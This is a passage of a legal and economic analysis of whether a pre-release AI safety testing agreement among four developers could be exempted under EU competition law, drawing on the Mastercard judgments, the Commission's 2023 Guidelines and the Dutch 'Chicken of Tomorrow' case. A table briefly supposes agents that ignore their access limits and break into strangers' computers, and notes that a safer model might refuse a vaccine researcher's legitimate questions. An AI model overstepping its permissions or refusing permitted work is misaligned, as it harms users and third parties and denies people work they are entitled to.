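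The developers could reply that the Court mentioned interaction only as a circumstance that makes the wider view particularly appropriate, and that *Compagnie Générale Maritime* did not require it. They could also describe much of the benefit as a gain in ordinary markets. If the tests prevent attacks on banks, hospitals and power companies, customers of those businesses get a more reliable service, perhaps at a lower price. These customers are consumers, though not of AI. If a lower insurance premium counts as a benefit to them, it would be strange not to count avoiding the disaster that the insurance covers.

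This reply is persuasive under the first condition, which requires the agreement to produce a real improvement, because the earlier cases accept improvements in almost any market. It is less persuasive under the second, because a bank's customers are users of the bank, not of the AI models. If every market that a catastrophe would disrupt counted as connected, no market would be excluded. The Court developed its rule for two groups that a card scheme has to attract together, and nothing in the judgment suggests that it had the whole population in mind.

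### Whether the reasoning applies to fair share

Even if society were a connected market, paragraph 241 might not help the developers. The Court of Justice described Lloyds's argument as concerning the first condition, and referred to that condition again in paragraphs 237, 240 and 242. If paragraph 241 concerns only that condition, it adds nothing for the four developers, because their agreement is already assumed to produce a real benefit.

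Some signs suggest that the Court meant more. Mastercard had asked why cardholders' advantages alone could not satisfy "the first two conditions", and in paragraph 247 the Court simply referred it to the reasoning it had just given. The Court also supported that reasoning with the passage on fair share in *Asnef-Equifax*, the case on the Spanish credit register. It therefore used the second condition to interpret the first, as the General Court had done, and then applied that interpretation to a question about both.

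The restrictive part of the judgment carries over to the second condition more easily than the generous part. If advantages on another market cannot by themselves satisfy the first condition, which accepts a wide range of benefits, they can hardly satisfy the second, which exists to protect consumers. But benefits that count under the first condition do not necessarily count under the second, because an agreement can produce a large benefit and still give too little of it to the people it harms.

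Scordamaglia-Tousis and Carrega, two competition lawyers in Brussels writing soon after the judgment, read the generous part of it literally and called it a "decisive departure" from the Commission's guidance. In their view, once companies prove a minimum advantage in the relevant market, benefits in related markets count even if different consumers receive them. But they discuss the balancing under Article 101(3) as a single exercise and do not ask whether the Court's reasoning applies to each condition. Their reading is therefore much safer to rely on for the first condition than for fair share.

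British courts had to answer the question directly, because supermarkets sued Mastercard and Visa for damages over the same kind of fee. The judges at first instance disagreed. In the Visa case, Mr Justice Phillips followed the paragraph 241 reading and held that cardholders' benefits could count towards the fair-share condition as long as merchants received some real advantage, even one smaller than their loss. In a Mastercard case, Mr Justice Popplewell held that merchants themselves must be no worse off.

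The Court of Appeal sided with Popplewell in 2018. It read paragraphs 240 to 242 of the Mastercard judgment as dealing with the first condition, and paragraph 247 as applying only the limit in paragraph 242 to the second condition. It held that gains to cardholders could not make up for merchants' losses unless the two groups were substantially the same. This agreed with paragraph 43 of the Commission's guidance, which the judges noted Phillips had not mentioned.

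The Court of Appeal's argument is doubtful where it states that merchants have no "appreciable objective advantages" unless their gains exceed their losses. The Court of Justice used the same phrase in paragraph 241 for advantages that are insufficient to make up for the harm. If merchants' gains had to exceed their losses before cardholders' gains could be considered, there would never be a shortfall for the cardholders' gains to fill. The Court of Appeal's simpler point, that paragraph 241 concerns a different condition, better supports its conclusion.

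In 2020 the UK Supreme Court reached the same result by different reasoning. It found the best available guidance in the opinion of Paolo Mengozzi, the Advocate General in *Mastercard*, who considered that consumers in the same market must receive the fair share. An Advocate General's opinion advises the Court of Justice before it decides but is not binding. According to slides from a Competition Law Association event, the Supreme Court also argued in paragraph 170 of its judgment that if companies could satisfy both conditions by adding up the benefits on the two sides, the second condition would be redundant, whereas it adds a requirement of fairness.

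Mastercard and Visa could have answered that the second condition would still matter, because a fair-share test covering both groups of consumers would at least not be met if banks kept the income from the fees. For a safety agreement, the Supreme Court's argument is almost impossible to answer. The developers cannot keep a lower risk of catastrophe for themselves, so if everyone's safety counted under both conditions, proving a large enough benefit under the first would automatically satisfy the second.

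*Order almost restored*, a briefing on the judgment by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that benefits on the other side of the market can help with the first condition but not with the second, unless the two sets of customers are substantially the same. These rulings do not bind the EU courts, and *Finality at last*, an account by the law firm Hausfeld, reports that the Supreme Court declined to refer the question to the Court of Justice. But the British judges were applying Article 101 itself, and theirs is the most thorough judicial treatment of the point. Developers who rely on paragraph 241 would be adopting the reading that two appellate courts rejected.

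Benefits beyond the €20 million may still count. In the card cases, the advantages on the issuing side went to cardholders while the losses fell on merchants, so the benefits arose in a different market and also went to different customers. The judges therefore had no reason to consider a benefit that arises outside the market but reaches the customers who bear the harm. In *Mastercard*, the Commission argued that a fair share must at least reach "the customers harmed by the restriction". The UK Supreme Court likewise asked what consumers in the affected market receive. Neither formulation requires the benefit to come from the product itself.

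The middle reading therefore fits the judgments best. It excludes the €440 million that goes to everyone else and includes the €60 million of protection that AI users receive. The main doubt comes from paragraph 242, which, read literally, still requires some advantage in the relevant market before any other benefit counts. The four developers meet that requirement with €20 million of better service, but they still need another €20 million of benefit to the same users.

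## Safety that users receive themselves or would pay for on behalf of others

The European Commission's 2023 Guidelines describe two kinds of individual benefit that could help the four developers make up the €20 million they still need. The developers could show that the tests improve the product by €40 million instead of €20 million, which would be an individual use value benefit. Or they could show that users would pay something to protect other people, which would be an individual non-use value benefit.

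Both terms come from a chapter on sustainability agreements, and most of the examples involve pollution, but the Commission's reason for counting the second kind of benefit applies more generally. It reasons that customers may see a product as better because of what it does for others, and that this is economically no different from any other gain in quality. The same reasoning should apply to AI models as well as to washing liquid.

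### Better products and concern for strangers

Use value is the benefit consumers get from using the product. The Commission's examples include vegetables that taste better or are healthier because farmers use organic fertiliser, and goods that last longer because manufacturers replace plastic with a more durable material. A lower price counts too. If detergent makers agree to sell concentrated liquid in smaller bottles, they save on materials, transport and storage, and the cheaper product may make up for the reduced choice.

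Non-use value comes from the customer's concern for others. A shopper may choose a washing liquid because it pollutes the water less, even though it cleans no better than its rivals. Others pay extra for furniture made from sustainably grown wood because they want to stop deforestation, or for cleaner fuel that doesn't benefit their engine.

AI safety measures can produce either kind of benefit, and some produce both:

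| Result of the measure | Gain to the user from using the model | Gain to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false answers | More reliable work | Usually small |
| Better security | Fewer leaks of the user's files | Fewer leaks of other people's details in those files |
| Agents that stay within their permissions | The agent doesn't delete the wrong folder | The agent doesn't break into a stranger's computer |
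| Refusal to help build a biological weapon | None, and possibly a loss | Lower risk of an attack |

The third row shows how a shared test before release can benefit both customers and other people. Suppose the testers find that an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, ignores limits on what it may access. Fixing the fault protects the customer's own files and everyone else's. The last row is different because the model may now refuse a vaccine researcher's legitimate questions. The developers would have to subtract that loss from the use value they claim.

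A user's own protection from a pandemic or a hijacked internet can count only as a collective benefit, because it is neither a benefit of using the product nor one the user would pay for on behalf of others.

Developers who add up these values without keeping them separate may count some of them twice. If they have ten million users, the €100 million cost of the delay is €10 per user. Each user values the better product at €2 and their own protection at €6, so each must value the safety of strangers at €2 for the agreement to break even. If a survey finds that users would pay an average of €10 for "a safer model", that figure may already include the €2 for the better product and the €6 for their own protection. If it does, developers who add those amounts to the €10 would claim €18 per user when the true total is €10.

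### What users' concern leaves out

Non-use value lets the calculation indirectly include benefits to the farmer in Kenya and the child born in 2040. The Commission accepts that customers may pay more to benefit society or future generations, and that this can include people outside the relevant market. But the safety of these people then counts only up to the amount users would pay to protect it. In the example, people who do not use AI services gain €440 million. If ten million users would each pay €2 on their behalf, €20 million of that benefit counts. If users would pay nothing, none of it counts, even if the tests might save many lives.

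The fair share condition is harder to meet when some customers are businesses. A software company that buys a model as an input will probably pay for strangers' safety only if its own customers or staff insist on it. If they don't, the value that households place on other people's safety would have to cover the company's losses from the delay as well.

Users who have never heard of a risk will not offer to pay to reduce it. Wolters Kluwer's *Valuing Sustainability?*, a 2015 blog post on a Dutch case about chicken welfare, criticised this consequence. If the law permits only cooperation whose benefits consumers readily value, agreements on prominent causes will pass while those on equally worthwhile but less visible ones fail. For instance, an AI agreement against deepfakes might pass, while one against an obscure technical failure that could do far more damage would not. Aránguez-Díaz (2024),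 in *A fair share of sustainability benefits for consumers*, also found shortcomings in how the Guidelines handle non-use value and collective benefits.

### Measuring what people would pay

Economists can estimate willingness to pay by asking people or by watching what they buy. The simplest survey asks for the highest price someone would pay for the better product. In a choice experiment, people choose between pairs of products that differ in price and other features, and economists infer the value of each feature from their choices. Purchasing data has the advantage that people are spending their own money, but it covers only products already on sale. Inderst and Thomas explain in *Measuring Consumer Sustainability Benefits* that answers about non-use value can be particularly sensitive to the context the survey gives.

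The Commission accepts survey evidence but warns that people may overstate or understate their preferences, often because the questions are hypothetical. It therefore wants surveys to give suitable context and take account of social norms, consumers' knowledge and habits, and how they expect others to behave. The companies need not measure every customer's willingness to pay, because the test is the overall effect on consumers.

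The parties to an agreement must, however, prove consumers' actual preferences and "avoid projecting their own preferences onto consumers". This rule is particularly relevant to AI developers. When AI lab employees asked for a pacing mechanism in July 2026, they showed what staff want, but their request doesn't establish whether a home subscriber would pay €2 or wait two months for safety.

Giving respondents information can bias their answers. In the United States, the Foundation for Food & Agriculture Research's *Broiler Survey Report Executive Summary Jan 2018* (2018) found that few respondents knew much about chickens bred to grow more slowly, and only 1.2% reported having bought one. Slow growth generally mattered less to them than other labels, except when the researchers supplied information in its favour. If the four developers wrote the introduction to their own survey, they could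 raise the answers considerably. An authority should insist that someone else write it.

### The Chicken of Tomorrow

The best-known attempt to apply these methods to an agreement between competitors also concerns chicken. In 2013 Dutch supermarkets and the poultry industry agreed on a minimum standard, the "Chicken of Tomorrow". The birds would live for 45 days instead of 40, with 19 to a square metre instead of 21. They would get more hours of darkness each day, and grain or straw to keep them occupied. Farms would emit less ammonia and fine dust. The supermarkets, which sold about 95% of the country's chicken, would stop selling chicken that fell below the standard.

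In *Economische effecten van 'Kip van Morgen'*, Mulder, Zomer and colleagues (2014) estimated for the Dutch competition authority whether shoppers would gain. They surveyed 1,603 members of a household panel and first explained how farmers keep chickens, because many people know little about it and picture it too favourably. Each person then chose fifteen times between buying one of two kinds of chicken or buying neither. The chickens differed in lifespan, outdoor access, space, stunning before slaughter, how many other people bought them, welfare supervision, and price. Each question included a reminder to consider one's own budget.

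The researchers converted the choices into money by dividing each feature's estimated influence on them by the influence of price. The coefficient was 0.625 for outdoor access and −0.284 for each extra euro, so outdoor access was worth 0.625 ÷ 0.284, or €2.20 per 500 grams. An extra day of life was worth 2.3 cents, and having one fewer bird per square metre was worth 11.2 cents. The agreement offered five extra days and two fewer birds per square metre, worth about 34 cents per 500 grams, or 68 cents a kilo.

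Mulder and colleagues added 14 cents for cleaner air, bringing the total benefit to 82 cents a kilo. They took this figure from standard estimates of what a kilo of pollution costs society or costs to prevent, not from the survey, and credited all of it to shoppers. They added nothing for lower antibiotic use because farmers had already cut it below the agreement's target.

The cost was €1.46 a kilo. Assuming shoppers paid all of it, they would lose 64 cents a kilo. Three other analyses of the answers gave losses between 40 cents and €1.07. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) concluded that the agreement did not qualify for an exemption.

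Shoppers cared about animal welfare and highly valued outdoor access and reliable stunning, but the agreement offered neither. In ACM's *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition*, the authority's chairman, Chris Fonteijn, said consumers would pay more for sustainable chicken if they knew how it was produced. AI users might likewise value safety in general but not think a particular set of tests is worth a two-month wait.

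The 68 cents may be too high. According to the same survey, shoppers would pay €5.99 more per 500 grams for chicken with one star from a Dutch animal welfare label, which cost only €1.50 more in the shops. At those values, the one-star chicken should have driven ordinary chicken off the market, but most of the chicken sold was still the cheapest kind. *Estimation of (Consumer) Sustainability Benefits from Horizontal Agreements* (Bartels, Inderst and Wentzien, 2024) compared the experiment with records of real household purchases and found that the experiment gave a value several times higher. Mulder and colleagues had assumed that any exaggeration would cancel out when they compared two kinds of chicken, but it evidently did not.

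The estimate may also have been too low. Inderst, Rhiel and Thomas (2022), in *Sustainability Agreements and Social Norms*, reanalysed the data and found that people valued the most basic chicken at €4.20 per 500 grams, down from €6.16, if only a few others bought it. An agreement that makes better chicken the normal choice could therefore increase how much more people will pay for it than for basic chicken, and a survey based on today's market would miss this.

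The argument could have reversed the result on the Dutch figures. Mulder and colleagues found that people would pay 75 cents more per 500 grams for chicken that many others bought. They added this amount to the value of both ordinary chicken before the agreement and the new chicken after it, so it cancelled out. If they had added it only to the new chicken, the benefit would have risen by €1.50 a kilo, and shoppers would have gained 86 cents a kilo instead of losing 64. But most people buy the usual chicken both before and after the agreement, so cancelling the amount seems right. Otherwise, the supermarkets would be credited with a gain because shoppers now think less of a product they can no longer buy.

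Inderst and colleagues acknowledge that the same person can have several equally genuine valuations, depending on what others do. They would let the importance of sustainability elsewhere in EU law guide the choice between these valuations. Developers making the same argument for AI safety would need similar support for it in EU law.

### What AI users would pay

No one appears to have published a survey or experiment on how much AI users would pay to protect strangers, or how long they would wait for a model that is safer for other people. The €2 per user in the example is therefore a guess.

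The closest evidence concerns benefits to users themselves. In a choice experiment, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) found that users would pay $11.20 a month to prevent people from reviewing their conversations, but only $2.97 to keep their data out of training. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label that guaranteed no leak of their data, and on average they bid close to the economically optimal amount. In *Preferences for Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Therapy Treatment*, 533 Australians chose between AI systems for cancer treatment and preferred the more accurate ones. The four developers could use the same methods to value fewer errors and better security, and the sums might be large enough to matter. But these results don't show that users would pay to protect other people, such as a farmer in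 Kenya.

Greater trust might also bring in customers. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something for AI agents, but not more likely to pay a larger amount. This does not show that testing would raise trust, or that existing users would value the result.

Polls on AI policy show strong support for safety, but respondents answer as citizens, and the questions do not attach a price to it. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 78% of 1,007 likely US voters preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI to no regulation, and 8% preferred no regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey experiment in seven countries on choices such as whether regulation should put innovation or safety first.

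The chicken case shows that this kind of support can be misleading. After the Dutch authority rejected the agreement, a poll commissioned by an environmental group found that 65% of the Dutch supported it (NL Times, *Survey*, 2015). The authority's study had found that the agreement would leave shoppers 64 cents a kilo worse off.

Some much larger figures do not measure what AI users themselves say they would pay. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* puts willingness to pay to avoid a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, but it calculates this from the value that US policymakers place on a life.

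A sound study would offer users a choice between a model now and a safer one in two months, and tell them that all four developers would wait. It would state separately how the tests would affect users' own work, their own risk and the risk to others. It would also help to use real money, as in *PRISM-X* (2026), where participants bid for a weekly AI subscription and could buy it at cost price if their bid was at least that high. Because the bid did not change the price, their best strategy was to state their true maximum. A study of the agreement itself would still be partly hypothetical, because researchers can provide a subscription but cannot make four companies delay their models.

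### What buying a less safe model reveals

An authority might think it needs no survey if users choose the fastest or cheapest model without asking how carefully the developer tested it, because this behaviour seems to show that they do not care about other people's safety. Zomer, Benning and colleagues observed something similar for chicken, where demand reflected people's concern for animal welfare only to a limited degree.

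When the risk is shared, users' purchases are weak evidence of how much they value safety. Suppose each of the ten million users would pay €2 for an agreement that makes everybody wait. A user who switches alone to a slower, more careful developer lowers the risk by at most about one ten-millionth as much as the agreement would. That is worth far less than a cent to her, so even a minor inconvenience is enough to deter her. All ten million may therefore buy the faster model even though they would all prefer the agreement. Their purchases show how they value a negligible reduction in risk, not the much larger one that the agreement offers.

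The Dutch survey gives this reply some support. Mulder and Zomer (2017), in *Dutch Consumers' Willingness to Pay for Broiler Welfare*, found that people valued a chicken more when many others bought it, and took this as a sign that consumers face a public-good dilemma. The reply is stronger for AI than for chicken. A shopper who pays more supports better conditions for a few birds whatever other shoppers do, so her refusal to pay is some evidence of how much she cares. An AI user's refusal to wait for a tested model is weaker evidence, because the untested models would stay on sale to everyone else even if she waited.

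Purchases can also change without an agreement. In 2020, ACM's *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* reported that virtually all the chicken on sale came from birds kept in better conditions than the blocked agreement had required. An authority could cite this to argue that the market eventually responds to buyers' preferences. That argument is reasonable for features that a label can certify and individual buyers can reward through their purchases, such as an AI service's privacy settings, but much less convincing for protection against a catastrophe that one careless developer could cause.

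Even so, the reply only removes one piece of evidence for indifference. The developers would still need positive evidence that users care.

The wording of the Guidelines may also limit the use of that evidence. The Commission describes non-use value as consumers' appreciation of the effect that "their sustainable consumption" has on others, and later ties it to voluntary, altruistic choices by individuals. On a strict reading, this covers only what a user would pay for the effect of her own purchase, which is almost nothing for a shared catastrophic risk. It would exclude the €2 she would pay for everybody to wait.

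A wider reading is more sensible. The Commission wants surveys to consider how people expect others to behave, which would make little sense if only the effect of a single purchase mattered. It also accepts that an agreement may be necessary even when customers are willing to pay, because the first company to act can be at a disadvantage. The developers should therefore be able to ask what users would pay if all four waited. But when individual purchases cannot cure a harm, the Commission deals with it mainly under collective benefits, and an authority that took the strict view would expect the developers to make their case under that heading.

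## Collective benefits and whether AI users overlap enough with the people protected

A collective benefit is a gain to a wider section of society that arises whether or not individual customers value it. In the larger example, users' own protection from a catastrophe is such a benefit, and it accounts for €60 million of the €500 million benefit to society. The Commission accepts such a benefit only if the users overlap substantially with the people the agreement protects. How this condition applies is unclear when an agreement protects eight billion people and only some of them use AI.

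### The Commission's test

The European Commission set out the test in section 9.4.3.3 of the 2023 Guidelines, paragraphs 582 to 589 in the Official Journal. It first explains that customers may refuse to pay more for a product made with a clean but costly technology, because other people get most of the benefit of the cleaner air. In that case, the air may improve only if producers agree to phase out the dirty technology.

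Paragraph 583 repeats the older exception for benefits in related markets with substantially the same consumers, which the Commission applied to Star Alliance's connecting routes. Paragraph 584 extends this exception "by analogy" to benefits that arise outside any market. Such benefits, clean air for example, have no customers, so the Commission refers instead to a "group of beneficiaries". A collective benefit can count if consumers in the relevant market "substantially overlap with, or form part of" that group and their share of the benefit is large enough to compensate them for the harm.

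Paragraph 585 illustrates the limits with two examples. Drivers who buy less polluting fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so this benefit can count towards their compensation. Sustainable cotton takes less water and fertiliser to grow, but the environment improves only where it is grown, and few people who buy clothes made from it live there. The Commission would therefore count this benefit only to the extent that buyers are willing to pay extra for it, as an individual non-use value benefit.

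Under paragraph 587, the parties must:

1. describe the benefits clearly and show that they have occurred or are likely to occur;
2. define the beneficiaries clearly;
3. show that the relevant market's consumers either form part of this group or have a substantial overlap with it;
4. show that these consumers' share of the collective benefit, together with any individual benefits they receive, outweighs the harm they suffer.

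The Commission particularly values reports by public authorities and recognised academic organisations as evidence. If the parties have no data from which to calculate the benefit, it will consider other evidence that shows a clearly identifiable and more than marginal positive impact on consumers. The Commission says it has little experience of measuring collective benefits and will give more guidance once it has dealt with enough real cases.

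Lawyers largely agree on how far this goes. Colangelo (2024) concludes that the Commission cautiously confirmed its traditional stance while considering broader forms of benefit. Simmons & Simmons' *Sustainability in the Commission's Revised Horizontal Guidelines* describes the test as a "narrow window" for collective benefits. Both descriptions are fair, because the benefit to non-users, here €440 million, is excluded however large it is. The overlap test only determines whether the users' own €60 million counts.

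### Developers outside the agreement

According to paragraph 586, an agreement will often have to cover much of the market before any collective benefit appears. If only two of ten washing machine makers drop their more polluting models, customers can buy similar machines from the other eight, and pollution hardly falls.

The Commission's example in paragraph 603 avoids this problem because every producer takes part. The producers agree to phase out the least efficient machines, which make up about 35% of sales. The average buyer of such a machine then pays at least €40 to €70 more, but recovers the money within one or two years through lower electricity and water bills. Cleaner air and water are an additional benefit.

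Market share is a reasonable measure of coverage for washing machines, since two machines of the same class pollute about equally. For AI it can be badly misleading. Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and four of them halve the danger from their own models by testing. If the danger is an accident that any of the models might cause, each developer contributes a fifth of the risk, and the total falls by 40%. But a terrorist who wants help with a weapon can use the fifth developer's model, so the risk of such an attack may hardly fall at all, even if that developer has only 1% of sales.

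An agreement with few members also does less harm to customers, since they can switch to companies outside it (footnote to paragraph 586). With AI, an outsider may reduce the safety benefit much more than it reduces this harm. A small outsider may lack the computing capacity to serve more than a few of the four developers' customers, so most of those customers would still wait two months. But serving a single terrorist could be enough to cause the harm the agreement is meant to prevent. The developers should therefore measure coverage by which companies have models capable of causing that harm, with separate figures for accidents and misuse.

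Under paragraph 593, even an agreement that covers a whole industry can meet the condition that some competition must survive, as long as the parties still compete vigorously on at least one important parameter, such as price.

### Whether AI safety is a sustainability objective

The overlap test appears in the chapter on sustainability agreements, which the European Commission defines as agreements between competitors that pursue a sustainability objective. The Commission's examples of such objectives include addressing climate change, reducing pollution, upholding human rights, ensuring a living income, fostering resilient infrastructure and innovation, and animal welfare, but not AI safety.

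But the list is open, since it "includes, but is not limited to" these examples and ends with "etc." The Commission defines sustainable development as society's ability to use today's resources without compromising future generations' ability to meet their own needs, and it includes economic and social development as well as the environment. An agreement that makes AI less likely to shut down a power grid fits the words "resilient infrastructure" quite naturally. An agreement that makes extinction less likely fits the general definition, because extinction would prevent future generations from existing and meeting their needs.

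An authority could object that this argument is too broad. Almost any safety measure protects people's ability to meet their needs, so a carmakers' agreement on brakes would also count as a sustainability agreement. The chapter exists because of the European Green Deal, the EU's plan to reach net zero emissions by 2050, and most of its examples concern the environment, food or working conditions. Still, the food example in paragraph 602 is a helpful precedent. Manufacturers agree on recommended fat levels in processed food, and the Commission treats the health benefits as a possible justification. If protecting people from their own diet is a sustainability objective, it is hard to see why protecting them from a pandemic should not be.

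Poscic, Martinovic and Krnetic Blecic (2026) examine the chapter as guidance for companies that want to combine digital and sustainability aims. Their work, which comes from a University of Rijeka project on regulating AI for sustainability, suggests that the chapter can apply well beyond fuel and cotton, but it does not establish that the chapter covers AI safety.

Whether an AI safety agreement counts as a sustainability agreement may not matter much, because the Commission says that sustainability agreements are not a distinct category under Article 101. The Treaty's four conditions are the same for every agreement, and the reasoning about overlap builds on general case law. If cleaner air counts as a benefit to drivers because they breathe it, a lower risk of a pandemic should count as a benefit to AI users because they could catch the disease.

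If the chapter does not apply, the developers can no longer rely on the phrase "form part of", which plainly covers AI users as a part of humanity. They are left with the narrower exception in the 2004 guidance, which requires the two groups to be substantially the same, and AI users and humanity are not.

Even if the chapter applies, it binds only the Commission. A national court hearing a damages claim from a software company that missed its launch could reject the idea of collective benefits, or accept it on easier terms. Paragraph 584 is a good indication of how the Commission would treat the four developers, but they would be unwise to rely on it as a defence in court.

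In the washing machine example, the Commission also counts lower pollution from power stations only to the extent that other regulation, such as the EU's emissions trading system, has not already dealt with it. By the same logic, safety that the AI Act already requires from each developer is not a benefit of the agreement. If the law would have produced half of the risk reduction anyway, the value of users' protection under the agreement falls from €60 million to €30 million.

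### Commission practice since 2023

The Commission invited companies to ask for informal guidance on new questions about sustainability agreements, but few did. According to De Brauw (2025), companies seem to have submitted no plans for sustainability cooperation for almost three years after the Commission revised the procedure in 2022.

The Commission issued the first letters in July 2025. One concerned port terminal operators, including Maersk's APM Terminals, that wanted to buy electric container-handling vehicles together and agree on minimum technical specifications (Claude, Fearns and colleagues, 2025, *Is Coordination Between Competitors Sustainable Under EU Antitrust Law?*). Few ports had bought such vehicles, because they were expensive and different suppliers' charging equipment did not work together. A&L Goodbody's *A Turning Point for Sustainability Cooperation under Competition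 Law* (2025) identifies this letter as the first in which the Commission applied the 2023 Guidelines to a sustainability agreement.

The Commission does not seem to have required the overlap test in its guidance on port equipment. According to Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement*, it accepted the plan on condition that the operators capped their pooled demand, so that the agreement would have no anticompetitive effects on suppliers. An agreement without such effects does not need an exemption, so the Commission has no reason to ask whether shipping customers overlap with the people who breathe the air around the ports.

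In the other letter, the Commission allowed carmakers to negotiate patent licences as a group, again finding no restriction by object and no likely anticompetitive effects. In the same month, it approved indicative prices for organic wine under special rules that exclude some farm agreements from Article 101. Claude and colleagues report that the Commission considered any possible restriction indispensable to reaching the sustainability standard. Those rules contain no fair-share condition, so the wine opinion is of little help to the four developers either.

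No Commission decision or EU judgment appears to have applied the overlap test so far. National authorities also give informal opinions, which could eventually show how the test applies to a real agreement but would not bind the Commission or the courts. The Belgian authority published one in December 2025 on a sustainability agreement between Comeos and Koffiecafe, according to CMS's *The Belgian Competition Authority’s new guidelines on sustainability agreements*.

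The four developers could ask the Commission to be the first to do so. A&L Goodbody names AI among the sectors that might seek similar guidance. The port operators and the carmakers each waited about seven months for an answer, longer than the delay the developers propose but short for a new legal question. Freshfields expects the Commission not to act against companies that respect every condition in a guidance letter, as long as circumstances do not change. Stibbe's *Solace for companies seeking guidance on sustainability agreements* is more cautious, and notes that the Commission, unlike the Dutch authority, does not promise immunity from later fines. In any case, a letter would not protect the developers from their customers' damages claims.

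### Two ways to measure overlap

With no case to follow, the developers have to work from the wording, and "overlap" can mean either the proportion of users who benefit or the proportion of beneficiaries who are users. If U is the number of users, B the number of beneficiaries and O the number of people who are both, the first proportion is O ÷ U and the second is O ÷ B.

In the hypothetical group of a hundred people, all thirty users and all seventy non-users benefit from the lower risk. So 100% of users benefit, and users make up 30% of the people who benefit. An authority could accurately call the overlap complete or rather small, depending on which percentage it uses.

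The words "form part of" support measuring overlap by the proportion of users who benefit, because a group can form part of another that is a thousand times larger. If most of the beneficiaries had to be users, the phrase would be redundant, since any group of users that met that requirement would already overlap substantially with the beneficiaries. The phrase also seems deliberate, as the European Commission used it both in paragraph 584 and in the list of things the parties must show. The Polish version in the Official Journal, the European Commission's *Wytyczne w sprawie stosowania art. 101 Traktatu o funkcjonowaniu Unii Europejskiej* (2023), has the same alternative in both places.

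Footnote 409 supports the opposite view, that most of the beneficiaries should be users. The Commission considers a substantial overlap with consumers less likely when collective benefits are "dispersed among a large section of society". This fits that view because each additional non-user who benefits lowers the proportion of beneficiaries who are users. If the test were instead the proportion of users who benefit, wider dispersion would make a substantial overlap more likely, since the more people an agreement protects, the more likely any particular user is to be one of them.

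The washing machine example also tends to support this view. The Commission reasons there that buyers receive a share of the environmental benefits because they make up "the overwhelming majority of the overall population". Their number would not matter if it were enough for buyers to be among those who breathe cleaner air.

However, the footnote can be read more narrowly, because "dispersed" may describe a benefit that reaches scattered individuals instead of everyone. If an agreement prevents one asthma attack per thousand inhabitants, the people it spares live all over the country, and few of them may have bought the product. Few users would benefit as well, so the footnote would be correct on either measure. The footnote also mentions only the overlap, not the alternative that consumers form part of the beneficiaries, and it gives a likelihood instead of a rule. It is therefore a weak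 basis for disregarding words that appear twice in the main text.

The fuel example gives limited guidance on how much overlap is needed. Nearly all drivers breathe the air, so close to 100% of them benefit. Many citizens, including all children, do not drive, so the proportion of citizens who are drivers is much lower. The Commission does not say which proportion makes the overlap substantial, or how high either must be.

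### Which measure fits the purpose

The fair-share condition protects the people harmed by a restriction of competition, so what matters is whether they benefit. The proportion of users who benefit measures this, whereas the proportion of beneficiaries who are users mainly reflects how many other people also benefit.

A comparison shows what goes wrong if the second figure decides the case. Suppose that a set of tests costs each of ten million users €10 and gives each of them protection worth €12. In one version, the tests protect nobody else. In the other, the cost and benefit to users are the same, but the tests also protect the EU's other 440 million inhabitants.

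| | Protects users only | Protects everyone in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain per user | €2 | €2 |
| Other people who benefit | 0 | 440 million |
| Users who benefit | 100% | 100% |
| Beneficiaries who are users | 100% | 2% |

If most beneficiaries must be users, tests that protect only users meet the fair share condition but tests that protect everyone do not. Yet the wider protection leaves 440 million people better off and nobody worse off. The condition is meant to benefit consumers, so it can hardly require a company to keep other people in danger.

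One of two respectable arguments for the other measure, the proportion of beneficiaries who are users, concerns evidence. When a benefit spreads across a continent, each person's part may be tiny and hard to verify, and developers may be tempted to invent a benefit of a few cents per user and multiply it by millions. A low proportion of users among the beneficiaries could warn an authority of this. But developers must already prove, as a separate requirement, that users gain more from the benefit than they lose, and they can't prove that with invented figures.

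The other argument starts from the European Commission's position that society should correct market failures primarily through public policy and regulation, and only secondarily through agreements between companies. As more of the benefit goes to people outside the market, the agreement looks more like a tax on users to provide public goods for everyone else, and only a legislature should impose taxes. This argument would be persuasive if users ended up worse off, but full compensation prevents that, so the agreement does not tax them.

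The case law that the Commission cites supports the same conclusion, although the Commission's formula does not. Read strictly, "substantially the same" would require both that a high proportion of users benefit and that a high proportion of beneficiaries be users. But in the card cases the people who paid were not the people who gained, which cannot happen when every user gains.

The better view is therefore that users overlap substantially with the beneficiaries if nearly all users benefit, no matter how many other people also benefit. A cautious developer would still calculate both the share of users who benefit and the share of beneficiaries who are users, because an official reading footnote 409 for the first time may well reach the opposite conclusion.

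### How the choice of market changes the figures

An EU-wide calculation requires the number of users, which is hard to establish. Surveys usually ask people whether they have used any generative AI, so their results include users of products from companies outside the agreement. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms and search engines to publish how many monthly users they have in the EU. But someone who uses two chatbots appears in both totals, and the figures leave out firms that buy access to a model for their own software.

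A lower risk of a worldwide catastrophe would benefit every chatbot user, along with everyone else. If 150 million of the EU's 450 million inhabitants were direct users, they would make up a third of the beneficiaries when only people in the EU count, and just under 2% when all eight billion people in the world do. Even if everyone in the EU used a chatbot, these users would make up less than 6% of the world's population.

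It is unclear which of these populations an authority should use. The Commission does not limit beneficiaries to people in the EU, and in the cotton example it accepts that an improvement abroad could in principle be a collective benefit. A comment on the draft guidelines had already raised the question in its title, which was whether European competition law should only care about clean air for Europeans (linked in Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The new sustainability chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines*, 2023).

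The chatbot market may also be the wrong market to use, because home subscribers, firms that buy access to a model, and programmers who use coding agents may not regard each other's products as substitutes. An authority could then find three separate markets, and the developers would have to compensate the users in each. The next table compares these markets using assumed numbers of users.

| Market | Assumed users in the EU | Users who benefit | Share of EU population | Share of world population |
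|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 150 million people | All | 33% | 1.9% |
| Coding agents | 5 million people | All | 1.1% | 0.06% |
| Model access, direct customers | 1 million firms | All, if the lower risk helps the business | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Model access, with indirect customers | 400 million people | All | 89% | 5% |

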